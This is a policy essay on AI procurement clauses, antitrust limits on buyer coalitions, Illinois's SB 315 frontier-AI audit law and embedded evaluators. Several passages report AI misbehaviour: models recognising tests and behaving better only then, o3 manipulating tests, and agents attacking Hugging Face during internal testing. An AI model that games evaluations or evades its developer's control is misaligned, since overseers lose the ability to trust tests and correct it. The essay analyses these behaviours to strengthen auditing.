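The clause on model changes is the hardest to write well. In some of the contracts Dawson reviewed, the vendor needs the customer's written approval for every update. If that included security fixes, the customer would stay exposed to a known flaw while its staff considered the repair. The clause should let the vendor install urgent fixes immediately and have them tested within, say, a week. It should also let the auditor repeat only the tests affected by an update. If the developer released a new version every two months and a full audit took three, the auditor would never catch up.

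A small vendor can rarely make a frontier developer accept the flow-down line. If the bank insisted on it, it might receive no bids, or bids from vendors that planned to ignore it. The bank could instead use a scoring system like the one Tillipman describes, requiring the lines that vendors can already meet and awarding extra points for an audit of the developer. Vendors would then have a reason to choose audited models, and the bank could require an audit once several developers had been audited.

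The remedy works only if the bank can manage without the assistant for a while, so it should keep a second supplier or enough staff to answer customers. The bank could also demand compensation if a signed claim turns out to be false. A small vendor may be unable to pay, which is a good reason to add an insurance requirement like those Dawson describes. However, an insurer would probably refuse to cover a deliberate lie.

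### What rival buyers may agree on

Buyers would have more influence if they all used the same clause, but competition law limits how they can arrange it. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict agreements between companies that harm competition. A company acting alone is usually free to refuse a supplier, but if 20 rival banks agree to refuse the same one, their agreement may be illegal.

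Such agreements raise legal concerns because buyers can use them to force down prices or shut out a company they dislike, and a safety requirement could disguise either aim. A $1 million audit is trivial for a developer with $65 billion in revenue but would take a tenth of the revenue of one with $10 million, so a joint demand could protect the largest developers from new competitors. These concerns would be stronger if some of the buyers also sold AI, as Microsoft does, because they would be raising their own rivals' costs.

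A genuine safety purpose helps, but it does not make every agreement among buyers lawful. Much of the legal risk depends on how many buyers take part, whether smaller developers can realistically comply, and whether a looser arrangement would work equally well. The risk would be greater if buyers named a single auditor, told one another what they pay for AI, or punished a member that bought an unaudited model.

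Buyers are usually safer if they agree on a standard and each decide separately whether to require it. Grocery chains did this through the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI), and the card networks each enforce their shared standard separately. AI buyers could publish a model clause through an open process that gives developers a say, accept any accredited auditor, and let each company change or ignore the clause.

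Because of this caution, no buyer can be sure the others will follow, so each still has a reason to wait. A regulator could solve this by requiring all banks to use the clause. The banks would then be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with one another.

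## Illinois's audit law and the missing standard for frontier AI

Lawmakers can also require developers to undergo audits, without relying on buyers to ask for them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to do this for frontier AI, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The audits start in 2028. They will mainly check whether each developer follows safety rules it wrote itself, because there is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be.

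### What the law requires

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer needs a yearly audit if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including its affiliates', of more than $500 million in the previous year. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). A company that small would fall far below the revenue threshold. The threshold's weakness is that a developer that sells very little could train a dangerous model and need no audit. Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize business customers, could therefore escape both the law and pressure from buyers.

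The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might do so by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

From January 1, 2028, each covered developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also address models the developer uses only internally, which a bank licensing a different model would have little reason to ask about.

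The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of it. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could threaten security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The Act provides only for a redacted copy, although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the state receives the full report. State officials may therefore have to rely on the developer's account of what it removed.

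Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a new model raised the revenue of a developer that takes in $65 billion a year by 5%, it would add about $8.9 million a day, so releasing it three hours earlier would bring in more than the maximum first penalty. The published report may worry the developer more than the penalty. Cooley, a law firm, warns that audit findings could direct regulators to a company's weaknesses and become evidence in lawsuits. A developer's liability insurer would therefore have good reason to read the report before renewing the policy.

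### A weak framework, perfectly followed

Suppose one developer promises to run 100 tests for dangerous abilities before each release but runs only 95, while another promises ten and runs all ten. The auditor should report a deviation at the first developer and none at the second, although the first tested its model far more thoroughly. The state could also fine the first developer for breaking its own framework. That developer would have a reason to promise less the following year, and the law allows it to change its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

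A developer can also avoid audit findings by making vague commitments. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) gives the example "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that a company had broken that commitment. Jensen Farms similarly passed its food-safety audit because the scoring rules did not deduct points for untreated wash water.

The audit is still useful to a buyer who reads the framework. Without the audit, a developer could publish strict rules and ignore them, and the buyer would not know. Once an auditor has confirmed that developers follow their frameworks, buyers can compare what the frameworks promise and avoid developers that promise too little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the audit's modest scope on the grounds that experts still disagree about how to measure safety, but it wants other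 states to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a similar gap. Since 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

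If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the software.

The city's law also applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer initially decides whether its own software does. If an employer has published no audit, a job applicant cannot tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law did not apply. Illinois avoids much of this problem because its thresholds are numerical and, from 2027, covered developers must register with a state agency that will publish their names. Outsiders will know which companies must be audited, even if the auditor has plenty of room to interpret "substantially complied".

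### Who chooses the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. SB 315 forbids making the fee depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. The law does not limit how many years an auditor can stay.

The law also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and does not define "financial interest." The ban would clearly cover an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it might not cover a consulting company that earned ten times as much from other contracts with the developer as from the audit.

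This problem has already come up outside Illinois. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The signers may compete with Accenture for this work, but Trustwave's history shows why the rule makes sense. People in the industry said Trustwave's cheap card-security audits helped it win more profitable contracts.

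Illinois could adopt part of the Gujarat remedy without much new administration. SB 315 already lets the state charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. An amendment could let the state collect audit fees the same way and assign each developer an auditor at random.

### What a mature standard would need

A standard for frontier AI would first have to set a limit on risk. SB 315 defines how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but it sets no probability of such a disaster at which a developer has to stop. A developer could comply whether it accepted a yearly chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000.

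The tests would also have to measure how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. Some models can recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction q of real situations, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The auditor will then measure:

Observed failure rate = q · (1 − r)

If q is 2% and r is 90%, the auditor sees a failure rate of 0.2%, or about two failures in 1,000 tests instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

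An auditor can reduce this error by using evidence from outside the tests, such as records of what the model did during training or when the developer's staff used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research works as an embedded evaluator, so it gains from this argument. But the July attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during internal testing, so a check of the finished model would have come too late.

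Two competent auditors should also reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The obvious measure, how often they agree, can be misleading. Imagine two auditors who judge the same set of commitments, and who each pass 90% of them at random. They would agree 82% of the time by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

P_observed is how often the auditors agree, and P_chance is how often they would agree by luck. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the two auditors agreed on 85% of the commitments, κ would be only about 0.17. There are too few frontier developers to compare auditors' overall verdicts this way, but one framework may contain dozens of commitments that two auditors could judge independently. Where they disagreed, the wording of the commitment or the standard would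 probably need work.

Finally, a standard should state which changes to a model require a new audit. SB 315 requires one audit a year, so a developer that released a model every two months could release six between audits. The developer would have to publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments with each new model, but the auditor might not check that report until the following year.

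Existing standards cover parts of this list. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1 covers agents built on other companies' models. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, such as access and independence, but sets no limit on risk. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They still decide how much risk is acceptable. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring software. An auditor could combine these documents to plan an evaluation, but would still have to ask the developer what counts as too dangerous.

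### What outsiders have seen so far

An auditor also needs information that the developer does not publish. Outside reviewers got much more of it in 2026 than in 2025, though the terms of access still varied widely.

| Review | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of OpenAI's o3 model, 2025 | Early and near-final versions | OpenAI reported findings where it considered them relevant |
| METR's review of four developers, early 2026 | Best internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public information | Developers approved which non-public details METR could disclose |
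| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, summer 2026 | Six days on site | The investigators published a report |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, data and staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions and controls the use of staff statements |

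In 2025, the outside organisations that examined AI companies mainly tested their models. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) list the US and UK government safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR had relatively little time to examine o3 but found that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 that covered more subjects, including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. None of these tests could show whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures.

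The Hugging Face investigation examined what had gone wrong inside a company. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from another non-profit. They had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism comes from the investigators themselves. If auditors have to rely on AI to read a developer's records, people will need to check a sample of its conclusions.

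In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, developers signed a White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and because it says "or", a developer that hired an evaluator to test a single model could claim to have honored the accord without letting anyone audit the company.

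Anthropic gave six METR staff computers, office space and access to its internal tools, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can redact information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

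OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own safety evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this closer to contract work, and it does resemble consulting more than an audit.

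Several researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, who can ask to speak to more staff (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The lack of a standard makes this first attempt harder to judge, but it does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier.

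The rule on employees' statements could matter most. If an employee tells Apollo Research about a problem, Apollo Research can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing account out of the report if no other evidence exists, although Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

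Employees may also hesitate to speak to the auditor. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. SB 315 would not fully remove this fear, because it protects safety staff who report dangers to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not to the auditor.

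There is no sign that a customer or insurer asked for any of these reviews. OpenAI tied its programme to the White House accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the programme to political pressure after the summer's incidents. As with Zoom and BP, outsiders gained influence after a visible failure.

### Enough auditors for 2028

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because traditional auditors may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, was more optimistic, pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and to large accounting firms that he said could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass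 landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

The audits would require fairly few people. If ten developers needed an audit and each audit took six people four months, as in Apollo Research's pilot, the work would occupy 20 people full-time for a year. But they would need rare skills, and AI developers can offer them much higher pay. Conflicts of interest would also exclude some of the best-informed candidates, especially developers' former employees.

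A shortage of methods may be harder to fix. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for frontier safety. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Such guidance could be enough for auditors to check whether a developer followed its own framework, since they can confirm whether the company ran a promised test without knowing whether it was the right test.

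### Law first or demand first

Industry groups that opposed the bill called its audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. On this view, buyers and insurers should create the profession first, and lawmakers should then require what has proved practical. Boiler inspection developed in that order, but Britain's private inspection bodies then opposed a compulsory scheme, so a profession that develops without a law may not welcome one.

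The recent history of frontier AI gives the demand-first view less support. METR and Apollo Research gained their experience mainly by working with developers and governments, and philanthropy has paid for much of the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a viable business model. Customers could provide one but have not yet.

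A legal requirement gives auditors a better reason to hire and train people, because they know the work will arrive in 2028. It also gives them a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which embedded evaluators have only if the developer agrees. However, legislators can weaken a law before it takes effect. New York's legislature included an audit requirement in its frontier AI law, then removed it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, perhaps partly because it requires relatively little of companies that already publish frameworks.

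Illinois's case for requiring a basic audit before the market is ready is stronger than the case for waiting, because buyers have had years to ask for one and each still has a reason to let the others pay. SB 315 removes that obstacle, because any bank or insurer will be able to read the published report for free. The law could also make purchasing departments complacent if they read only the summary of an Illinois audit, as they do with SOC 2 reports.

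Buyers who do read the report could demand what the law lacks, such as a stricter framework or new tests whenever the model changes. They could also penalize a developer more heavily than the law does by taking their business elsewhere. Losing the 51 customers in the earlier example would cost a developer 51 times the maximum fine for a first violation every year. A company signing a three-year contract in 2027 could already require the developer to send its first Illinois report as soon as it appears, and reserve the right to end the contract if the report describes a serious deviation that the developer does not correct.
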